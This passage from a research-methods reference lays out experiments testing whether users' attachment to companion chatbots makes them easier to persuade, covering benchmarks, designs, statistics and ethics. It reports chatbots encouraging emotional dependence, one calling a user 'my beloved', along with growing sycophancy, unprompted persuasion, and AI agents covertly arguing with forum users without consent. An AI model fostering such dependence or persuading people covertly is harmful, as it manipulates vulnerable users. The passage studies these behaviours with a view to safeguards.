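A study that measured attitudes only in the chat would report that attachment nearly doubles persuasion. Most of that result would come from attached users being agreeable while talking to Mira.

The safest arrangement is a survey on another website, preferably a day or more later, that doesn't mention the persona and that people know the persona will never see. Randomly assigning where people answer, as in the table, also lets researchers measure the politeness, which may be useful because it sometimes has consequences. For example, if an operator put a petition inside the app, a signature given while talking to Mira would count even if the user regretted it the next day.

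Even in a separate survey, participants can feel pressure to please researchers. Someone who rates the congestion charge, hears Mira defend it and immediately rates it again can guess what the study is about. Attached users may react to this differently from unattached ones. Some might report agreement to make Mira look good, while others might deny that they changed their minds so that Mira isn't accused of manipulation.

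Hiding the key question among others makes it less obvious which one matters. Smith and colleagues did this at the start by having people rate eight statements, but afterwards they repeated only the statement people had discussed. Repeating all eight would have concealed the purpose better and shown how much people's answers changed on subjects the AI never mentioned.

### Tests of the chatbot itself

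Other researchers test the model without human participants. This is cheap and quick, and it shows how a chatbot behaves when a user seeks a bond or asks for advice.

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) presents a benchmark, or standard test, of 368 messages that a user seeking companionship might send. In one, the user says the chatbot is the only one who truly understands them. The messages cover 31 kinds of behaviour that the researchers found in 53 Reddit posts about emotionally significant conversations with AI. A second language model judges whether each reply encourages companionship, for example by claiming human feelings, or maintains a boundary, for example by suggesting the user talk to a friend.

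All four models in the original test encouraged companionship more often than they set boundaries. This tendency was strongest in Google's Gemma-3 and weakest in Microsoft's Phi-4. The models also differed in when they set boundaries. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when users talked about love or friendship, but among the least likely to set boundaries when users revealed a vulnerability such as loneliness or grief. These models are now old. Each test also consists of one message and one reply, so it can't show what happens as a user becomes more attached.

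*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to conversations of up to 12 turns. A language model plays one of four users, such as a recently widowed retiree, and gradually treats the chatbot as more human, expresses more attachment or depends on it more. In some conversations it does all three, and in a control condition it does none. A judge model scores every reply from 0 (the chatbot kept a boundary) to 3 (it actively encouraged the user). The researchers ran 800 conversations with eight models from four companies.

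When the simulated user did all three, every model except the two Claude models became significantly more encouraging than in the control condition (six of eight). Average scores across all conditions ranged from 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for an older, fast version of Grok. A score of 1 is neutral, so even the highest average is not alarming. But by the twelfth turn of the most intense conversations, the Grok models and Gemini 3 Flash scored above 1.5. In one trial run of 36 turns, the older Grok called the user "my beloved".

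The main judge and the simulated user were both Claude models, which might have favoured the Claude models among the eight tested. A second judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, ranked the eight in almost the same order, so the ranking is probably sound. The size of the differences is much less certain. The highest average was 7.1 times the lowest according to the first judge but only 2.4 times according to the second. In 24 main comparisons between an escalating user and the control, the judges reached different conclusions 10 times, and in 7 cases they disagreed about whether the model had become more or less encouraging. Without human ratings, it is impossible to tell which judge was more accurate.

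A third test checks whether models use persuasive techniques without being asked to. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations that started from ordinary Reddit questions about marketing, politics, mental health and how things work. They then used a language model to check the replies for 40 persuasive techniques. When the five models had no instruction to persuade, 7,654 of their 7,657 replies contained at least one technique, compared with 63% of popular human comments on the same questions. Appeals to logic were the most common, appearing in 69% of the AI replies and 23% of the human comments.

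Those figures are less worrying than they sound, because the list of persuasive techniques includes logical reasoning and encouragement. A chatbot that explains why the sky is blue, or tells a depressed student that things can improve, would count as using one. It is more informative to compare the models with people on Reddit, who relied more on negative emotions and personal experience. The models reasoned and cited evidence, which is also what works best in persuasion experiments. In conversations about mental health, 53% of the AI replies used encouragement, compared with 20% overall. If people talk to companion chatbots mostly about their feelings, they may encounter quite different techniques from those used in political experiments.

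None of these scores can show that a chatbot persuaded anybody, because the "users" are language models or prewritten messages rather than people. Poungpeth and colleagues note that a message can contain a persuasive technique without being persuasive. Storytelling, for example, is a well-known persuasive technique, but it worked less well than plain information in the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

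INTIMA and CoMPASS are a further step away from persuasion, because they measure how much a chatbot encourages a bond, and people may not form one in response. In the month-long trial, the strongest dose of relationship-seeking produced less attachment than a moderate dose, so a model with a higher score could even produce *less* attachment. If it did produce more, researchers would still have to test whether attached users changed their minds more.

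The tests are more useful for checking the chatbots that researchers plan to use in a persuasion experiment. A relationship-seeking Mira should score higher on INTIMA than an impersonal one, but both should use about the same number of claims and persuasive techniques when they argue for the congestion charge. If the relationship-seeking version makes twice as many claims, the researchers can correct it before anyone takes part.

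## Experimental designs that separate the relationship from the arguments

Suppose researchers have made some people more attached to Mira than others, and can measure opinions without politeness distorting the answers. They still have to decide who hears which arguments, and from which chatbot. If they get this wrong, they could mistake an effect of what the chatbot said for an effect of the relationship.

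### The formula, and why each group needs its own control

Let R be 1 for people who have a relationship with the chatbot and 0 for people who don't. Let P be 1 for people who receive a persuasion attempt and 0 for people who don't. Y is a group's average outcome, such as support for the congestion charge from 0 to 100. Relational amplification is

(Y[R=1, P=1] − Y[R=1, P=0]) − (Y[R=0, P=1] − Y[R=0, P=0])

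This is the persuasion effect with the relationship minus the persuasion effect without it, provided that both groups hear the same arguments. The formula needs four groups, and researchers may be tempted to save money by using one control group for everybody. These invented averages show what can go wrong:

| | No argument | Argument for the charge | Persuasion effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month with Mira | 56 | 61 | 5 points |
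| A month with an impersonal chatbot | 50 | 56 | 6 points |

The month with Mira raised support by 6 points without any argument, perhaps because Mira kept sympathising about traffic jams. If the only control group were the people with the impersonal chatbot, that rise would be counted in Mira's effect, which would seem to be 61 − 50 = 11 points, and amplification would seem to be 5 points instead of −1.

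Similarly, in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking chatbots raised belief in AI consciousness although nobody had told them to argue for it. A shared control group would probably mislead researchers testing whether Mira could persuade people that AI deserves legal rights, because the relationship alone could change people's views on the subject.

### Splitting the difference between the relationship and the content

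Outside an experiment, Mira and an unfamiliar chatbot would make different arguments. Let E(R, A) be the persuasion effect for people with relationship R who hear arguments A, where A is 0 for the unfamiliar chatbot's arguments and 1 for Mira's. The total difference between the two chatbots then has two parts:

E(1, 1) − E(0, 0) = [E(1, 0) − E(0, 0)] + [E(1, 1) − E(1, 0)]

The first bracket is relational amplification, with the arguments fixed. The second is the effect of Mira's different content. Here are some invented persuasion effects:

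| | Unfamiliar chatbot's arguments | Mira's arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Without the relationship | 5 points | 7 points |
| With the relationship | 6 points | 10 points |

The total difference is 5 points. If researchers measure the effect of the relationship using the unfamiliar chatbot's arguments, the relationship adds 1 point, which leaves 4 for the content. If they use Mira's arguments instead, the relationship adds 3 points (10 − 7) and the content adds 2 (7 − 5). Both answers are correct, and researchers should report both. They differ because Mira's arguments work especially well on people who have a relationship with Mira.

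Mira's content could differ because a relationship-seeking model writes differently, or because its users tell it more. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots over repeated sessions, people felt closer to the chatbot over time and told it more about themselves. The study can't show whether closeness caused the disclosure. Users also influence the content by objecting, and in Tomaino's experiments, how much people objected changed with whether their partner was described as human or AI.

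An operator who wants to win support for the congestion charge cares about the whole 5 points. But to find out whether attachment makes the same case more convincing, researchers have to isolate how much of that comes from the relationship.

### Randomising the relationship, then scripting the argument

The most direct design is a two-by-two factorial experiment, which randomises both the relationship and the argument. Researchers randomly assign people to spend several weeks with either a relationship-seeking version of Mira or an impersonal one. They then randomly assign half of each group to hear the argument and the other half to talk about something unrelated. Lonely or trusting people should be spread about evenly across the four groups.

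An impersonal chatbot is a better comparison than no chatbot, because people also get used to a chatbot they have no special bond with. In every group in *Tailored to you*, people came to see the chatbot as more competent and more useful. If the comparison group had no chatbot, researchers would attribute that whole change to the relationship. But people become a little attached to the impersonal version too, so the experiment compares more attachment with less and will probably understate the effect of having a bond at all.

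Dropout can undo the randomisation. If people who dislike the impersonal version quit in the first week, those who stay may be unusually easy-going, and perhaps easier to persuade. Kirk and colleagues mostly avoided this problem. They paid bonuses for completed weeks, let people miss one session a week, and found no difference in dropout between their versions. It also helps to wait until the last day to assign people to hear the argument or not, so that earlier dropout can't depend on that assignment.

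If each version writes its own arguments, a factorial experiment measures the total difference rather than amplification. The simplest solution is a fixed script that both versions deliver word for word. Yazan and colleagues came fairly close to this in their flood-barrier experiment. They set the model's temperature, which controls how random its wording is, to zero and gave participants a list of questions to ask, but the wording still varied.

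Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, explain why live conversations are hard to standardise. In an earlier experiment on conspiracy theories, a chatbot called DebunkBot wrote 1.4 million words from a one-paragraph prompt, and each participant's replies affected what it wrote next. They conclude that a randomised trial of a chatbot can't control the intervention itself. Such a trial can't control the wording, but random assignment still shows the effect of talking to one version of the chatbot instead of another. It can't show which part of the conversation was responsible.

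The drawback of a script is that it can't respond to the user. If a woman tells Mira that she cycles to work and Mira carries on about bus lanes, she may mind more than she would with a stranger, and the experiment would then understate amplification. She may also notice that Mira suddenly sounds impersonal. A compromise is to write replies to the 20 or so most common objections in advance and let the model choose among them.

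### Replaying the arguments or switching the persona

A replay experiment separates the effect of Mira's arguments from the effect of the user's relationship with Mira. Researchers let Mira argue freely with attached users and save the conversations. An unfamiliar persona then presents Mira's arguments to other people, and Mira presents the unfamiliar persona's arguments. The experiment therefore covers all four combinations of relationship (attached or unfamiliar) and arguments (Mira's or the unfamiliar persona's).

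An argument written for one person may not suit another. Mira might tell a nurse that the charge would shorten the drive to night shifts, but that would matter little to a retired teacher, whoever said it. The replay would then make Mira's arguments look weaker than they were. Researchers can pair people with similar jobs and commutes, but they also have to remove private details about one participant before showing the arguments to another.

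Researchers could instead give the unfamiliar persona the information Mira has about the user. Just before the conversation, the persona could receive a memory summary like those Kirk and colleagues used, which listed facts about the user, the user's preferences and emotions, and the AI's previous advice. If the persona then persuades the user as well as Mira does, Mira's advantage probably came from this information. The persona should use the summary only to choose its arguments, because most people would find it unsettling if a stranger mentioned their divorce.

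In a source-switch experiment, all participants spend the same few weeks with Mira and are then randomly assigned to hear the scripted argument from either Mira or an unfamiliar persona. Both groups have the same history and are equally attached to Mira, so getting used to AI can't explain a difference between them. In Sasaki and Inaba's study, people had their friendly chat only with Yuu. Randomising whether they had it with Yuu or with the persuader would have made the study a short version of this experiment.

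The switch itself may affect people. Users who expected Mira might resent the replacement, and part of the gap would then come from that resentment. Or their fondness for Mira might extend to the new persona, which would hide a real effect. Such a spillover is plausible because the companion users whom Hwang and colleagues studied came to see an unfamiliar Study Bot more like their own companions. Adding a group that spent the same weeks with an impersonal chatbot can help detect both problems. Researchers should also be careful how they introduce the new persona, because calling it "a friend of Mira's" may let it benefit from the bond.

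### Varying the dose

An experiment that varies a chatbot's relationship-seeking across several levels can test whether persuasion follows the same pattern as attachment. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment was highest at a moderate level of relationship-seeking, while the model's sycophancy kept rising with each level. If attachment makes people easier to persuade, persuasion should also be highest at a moderate level. If sycophancy matters instead, persuasion should keep rising or keep falling as relationship-seeking increases. An experiment with only a warm and a cold chatbot couldn't distinguish these two explanations.

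A peak in persuasion at the moderate dose wouldn't be conclusive, because people also found that dose the most engaging. Changing the dose also changes the arguments, unless every version uses the same script.

### Encouraging people to start or stop

Researchers can offer a random half of participants a free subscription to a companion app, even though they can't make people use it. Suppose 40% of those offered the subscription use Mira regularly, compared with 10% of the others, and an argument for the charge moves the two groups by 5.9 and 5 points respectively. The extra 0.9 points come from the 30% of people who use Mira only because of the offer, so the estimated amplification among them is 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3 points.

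This calculation assumes that the offer affects persuasion only by getting people to use Mira. If gratitude for the gift also makes people easier to persuade, the estimate is too high. The estimate also applies only to people who would start using a companion because it was free, and they may be less devoted than those who sought one out. Because the groups differ by only 0.9 points instead of 3, the experiment needs about 11 times as many participants.

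The reverse approach is to pay existing users to stop. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment with 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States. Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and were randomly assigned to do so for either one day or two weeks.

Researchers could interrupt people's use of companions in the same way, but someone who has gone two weeks without Mira isn't equivalent to someone who never used it. Some users would miss it and might be especially receptive when they came back. According to its title, the ChatGPT study found that stopping made people less lonely, which might itself change how easily they are persuaded. The most attached users are also probably the least willing to give up their companion for $40 a week.

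### Testing people's own companions

Existing users have stronger bonds than any trial is likely to create. Researchers could recruit them and randomise whether their own companion's persona or an unfamiliar one delivers a scripted argument. Loneliness couldn't explain a difference in persuasion between the groups, because lonely people would be equally common in both. But a larger difference among the most attached users would still be only a correlation.

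These experiments are hard to run because operators control the personas. Jeong and Jung's experiment on a South Korean platform shows that randomising a persona's messages is feasible, but an operator may not want to publish evidence that its product manipulates people. Without the operator's help, researchers would have to ask users to paste the script into the app, and users would then know that the argument wasn't Mira's.

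### Checking whether the arguments match

When a model writes its own arguments, researchers should check how much the arguments differ between versions of the chatbot. They can remove names, emojis and terms of affection, then ask people who don't know which version wrote each text to rate how convincing it is. They should also count the words and checkable claims in each text.

Small differences in these counts could matter. If each extra claim adds about 0.3 points, as the largest British experiments on political persuasion suggest, ten more claims would make Mira 3 points more persuasive even if the bond had no effect.

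Blind ratings help find obvious mismatches between two texts, but they can't show that the texts are equally persuasive. Chen and colleagues, who compared chatbots with campaign adverts, warn that people's ratings of how persuasive a message is rarely match how much it changes minds. A better test is to show both texts to people who have no relationship with either chatbot and measure their opinions before and after.

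If the arguments vary between users, adjusting for their length in the analysis can create the same kind of bias as adjusting for trust. Attached users may ask more questions and so receive longer answers, which would make length partly a result of the relationship.

### Why measured trust is weak evidence of a mechanism

Suppose the relationship adds 3 points to persuasion and also raises relational trust. To test whether trust is the mediator, researchers usually check how much of the 3 points remains after adjusting for trust. If M is how far each person moves and T is their trust, they fit two equations:

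M = a + cR

M = a′ + c′R + bT

They then treat c − c′ as the part of the effect that works through trust.

Simonsohn (2022), in *Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid*, explains why mediation analysis goes wrong even in a randomised experiment. The relationship was randomly assigned, so c is a fair estimate of its effect, but trust in Mira was not, so b and c′ can both be wrong. For example, agreeable people may trust Mira more and also be easier for anyone to persuade.

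Suppose the relationship raises trust by 10 points out of 100, but trust has no effect on persuasion. Because agreeable people both trust more and move more, each extra point of trust goes with 0.2 points more movement. The analysis would give 10 × 0.2 = 2 points as the part of the relationship's 3-point effect that works through trust, when the true figure is zero. In a simulation by Simonsohn, a variable that played no part in an effect appeared to explain all of it.

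Wardle and colleagues criticise persuasion experiments for not measuring relational trust beforehand. Measuring it first would ensure that the argument hadn't created the trust, but agreeable people would still distort the result. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, point out that researchers can't directly test whether such hidden traits exist, even in a randomised experiment. They therefore recommend a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong a hidden trait would have to be to produce the result. In this example, a trait that linked each point of trust to 0.2 points of movement would be enough. If such a trait seems plausible, the evidence that trust caused the movement is weak.

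*The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* (Bullock and Green, 2021) proposes changing the treatment instead of relying on statistical adjustment. One version of Mira could show concern for the user, another could show knowledge of transport, and a third could do neither. If only the caring version increases relational trust, and only that version is more persuasive, trust becomes a more plausible explanation. The caring version might still work by improving people's mood.

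Researchers could also lower trust directly by telling a random half of participants that the operator chose Mira's argument. If this cut amplification from 3 points to 1, trust would probably be involved. But the result could mean either that the bond makes Mira more persuasive by raising people's trust, or that the bond makes her more persuasive only when people already trust her.

### Separating exposure from acceptance

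A study that pays people to hear an argument measures only acceptance. To also measure exposure, researchers can randomly assign people to a forced condition, where the argument is part of the session, or a free condition, where Mira offers to talk about the charge and the user can say no. The forced condition shows whether attached users are easier to convince, and the free condition shows how much attachment would matter in a real app. The chat logs show how many people listened and for how long.

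The analysis has to include everyone in the free condition, even people who chose not to listen. Attached users might listen out of loyalty, while other people might listen only if they care about transport, so comparing only the listeners would mean comparing groups that differed from the start.

Including them makes the average effect much smaller, so the experiment needs many more participants. *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), a study of how TikTok videos affect American views of China, estimated that it would need about 500 respondents if the researchers chose what people watched and about 6,000 if people chose for themselves.

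### How many people an experiment needs

Amplification is a difference between two differences, so it contains the random error of four averages. If each group has *n* people and the standard deviation is σ, its standard error is 2σ/√*n*. To have an 80% chance of detecting an amplification of Δ points with a two-sided test at the 5% level, researchers need

*n* = 4σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ Δ²

people in each group. The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With a standard deviation of 25 points and an amplification of 3 points, *n* is about 2,180, or roughly 8,700 people in all. Detecting an ordinary persuasion effect of 3 points would take only two groups of about 1,090.

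Asking about people's attitudes beforehand reduces the number of participants needed. If the earlier answers correlate at 0.8 with the later ones, they account for 0.8² = 64% of the variation, so the experiment needs only 36% as many people, or about 785 per group. The correlation will probably be lower if researchers ask a month before the argument, so it is better to ask again in the final week, among questions on other subjects.

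Most experiments on chatbot warmth are far too small to detect amplification reliably unless it is large. With 100 people per group and no earlier measurement, amplification would have to be about 14 points to give an 80% chance of detection. Even with an earlier measurement that correlates 0.8 with the final one, it would have to be more than 8 points.

Researchers also need fewer participants if the chatbot argues for the charge with some people and against it with others. If Mira moves both groups by 8 points in opposite directions, they end up 16 points apart, which is easier to detect than an 8-point gap from a control group. An average amplification of 3 points then appears as a 6-point difference, so each group needs only a quarter as many people (about 545, or just under 200 with the earlier measurement). This design also removes the bias from a shared control group, because a change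 that Mira causes without arguing affects both sides equally. But without a neutral group, researchers can't tell whether people moved equally in both directions.

### Consent and the choice of topic

Participants should know that they are talking to an AI and that it may try to influence them, but a warning changes the result. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade reduced persuasion on all 60 of the UK policies tested, by an estimated 2 points or more on each. A reasonable compromise is to tell everyone at the start, including the control groups, that some conversations may include persuasion, without saying which. The notice might still leave attached users less suspicious than others, so the experiment would measure amplification among people who have had a mild warning.

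Running these studies without any consent is unacceptable. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines the tactics of AI agents that secretly argued with people on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The agents were part of a field experiment that the researchers later discontinued. Wardle and colleagues call the experiment unethical and note that it broke the forum's rules. People who had confided in a companion chatbot for months would have even more reason to feel betrayed by a secret experiment.

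The topic should be one where changing someone's mind does little harm, such as whether libraries should open later in the evening. Medical treatment, debt and the user's own relationships are unsuitable. Arguing both sides also has an ethical advantage. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes election experiments in which the researchers randomised the direction of persuasion so that they wouldn't shift opinion overall. The drawback of harmless topics is that people don't hold strong views on them, so attachment might matter more for library hours than for immigration.

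### Debriefing, privacy and ending the bond

A debriefing should tell people which conversations were persuasive and give them the best arguments on the other side. Some evidence suggests this works. When Costello and colleagues corrected the false claims a chatbot had made for a conspiracy theory, the increase in belief disappeared. But their participants had known the chatbot only briefly, and Wardle and colleagues point out that most guidance on debriefing assumes a single false post or article. Someone who trusts Mira more than the researchers may not accept their correction. Researchers should therefore measure opinions again after the debriefing, and could also have Mira deliver the correction.

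Wardle and colleagues also point to people whom a chatbot fails to persuade. One DebunkBot participant complained of being "sick of talking to a pile of wires". Such people may leave with stronger views than before or a lasting distrust of AI, which can't be seen in an average persuasion effect.

Chat logs are also hard to anonymize, because people tell companions things that could identify them even without their names. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, OpenAI and MIT got explicit consent to use participants' conversations, and OpenAI removed personal information before MIT received them. Guingrich and Graziano instead asked for the chat logs at the end of their Replika study, so that people would talk naturally. Asking at the end lets participants see what they would be sharing, but by then they have already written it. Asking at the start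 and letting people withdraw individual conversations later would be better.

Minors should not take part, because they can't give full consent by themselves and a study of adults can answer the main question. Researchers should also exclude adults in crisis. Short questionnaires on depression and anxiety can help identify them. But researchers should not exclude everyone who is lonely, because that would leave out many of the people most likely to become attached. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button that ended the conversation and alerted the researchers, and they used it only for technical problems.

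Researchers who deliberately create a bond are responsible for how it ends. They should tell participants the end date on the first day, remind them during the last week and let them say goodbye. The persona should never plead with them to stay. At the end of their trial, Kirk and colleagues explained its aims and gave everyone resources on relationships with AI. 93% of participants agreed that they had enjoyed the study, but people can enjoy a study and still miss the chatbot. The risk is greater with existing users, because an experiment could damage a relationship they rely on and can't easily replace.

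### A recommended protocol

The following protocol is this reference's own synthesis, and no published study has used it. It combines a factorial experiment with a source switch and needs to enroll about 3,000 adults so that about 2,700 finish.

1. **Create the difference in attachment.** Two-thirds of participants talk to a moderately relationship-seeking Mira for ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and the rest talk to an impersonal version of the same model. Both versions have memory and discuss the same personal topics. Neither mentions the policy that the experiment will later test.
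2. **Measure before persuading.** In the final week, a separate survey measures attachment, relational trust, trust in competence and attitudes to eight local policies. If attachment doesn't differ between the two versions, the experiment can't test amplification.
3. **Assign the last conversation.** Half of Mira's users talk to Mira and half to an unfamiliar persona, while the remaining participants talk to their usual impersonal chatbot. In each of these three groups, chance decides whether the chatbot argues for one of the policies, argues against it or discusses something neutral. That makes nine groups of about 300.
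4. **Fix the arguments.** Every chatbot uses the same prewritten case and the same replies to common objections. The researchers check every claim and test the text on strangers first.
5. **Measure away from the chatbot.** Participants answer all eight policy questions on another website the next day, and again four weeks later.
6. **Measure the content separately.** After the next-day survey, Mira and the impersonal version argue about a second policy in their own words. Strangers then read both sets of arguments, with private details removed, so that the researchers can compare how persuasive they are without a bond.
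7. **End the relationship and debrief.** Participants say goodbye to the chatbot after the second argument. They get a full explanation and the opposing arguments after the four-week survey, or immediately if they withdraw.

If earlier and later attitudes correlate at 0.8, a comparison of any two of the three groups in step 3 would have an 80% chance of detecting an amplification of about 2.4 points. At £12 an hour, the rate Kirk and colleagues paid, the four weeks of conversations would cost about £120,000.

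The researchers should state in advance how they will interpret the main patterns, such as these (with invented persuasion effects):

| Mira argues with its own users | New persona argues with Mira's users | Impersonal chatbot argues with its own users | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 5 points | 5 points | The bond makes Mira more persuasive |
| 8 points | 8 points | 5 points | A month with Mira makes people easier for any chatbot to persuade |
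| 8 points | 5 points | 8 points | Familiarity helps, or people dislike the replacement, and the bond adds nothing |
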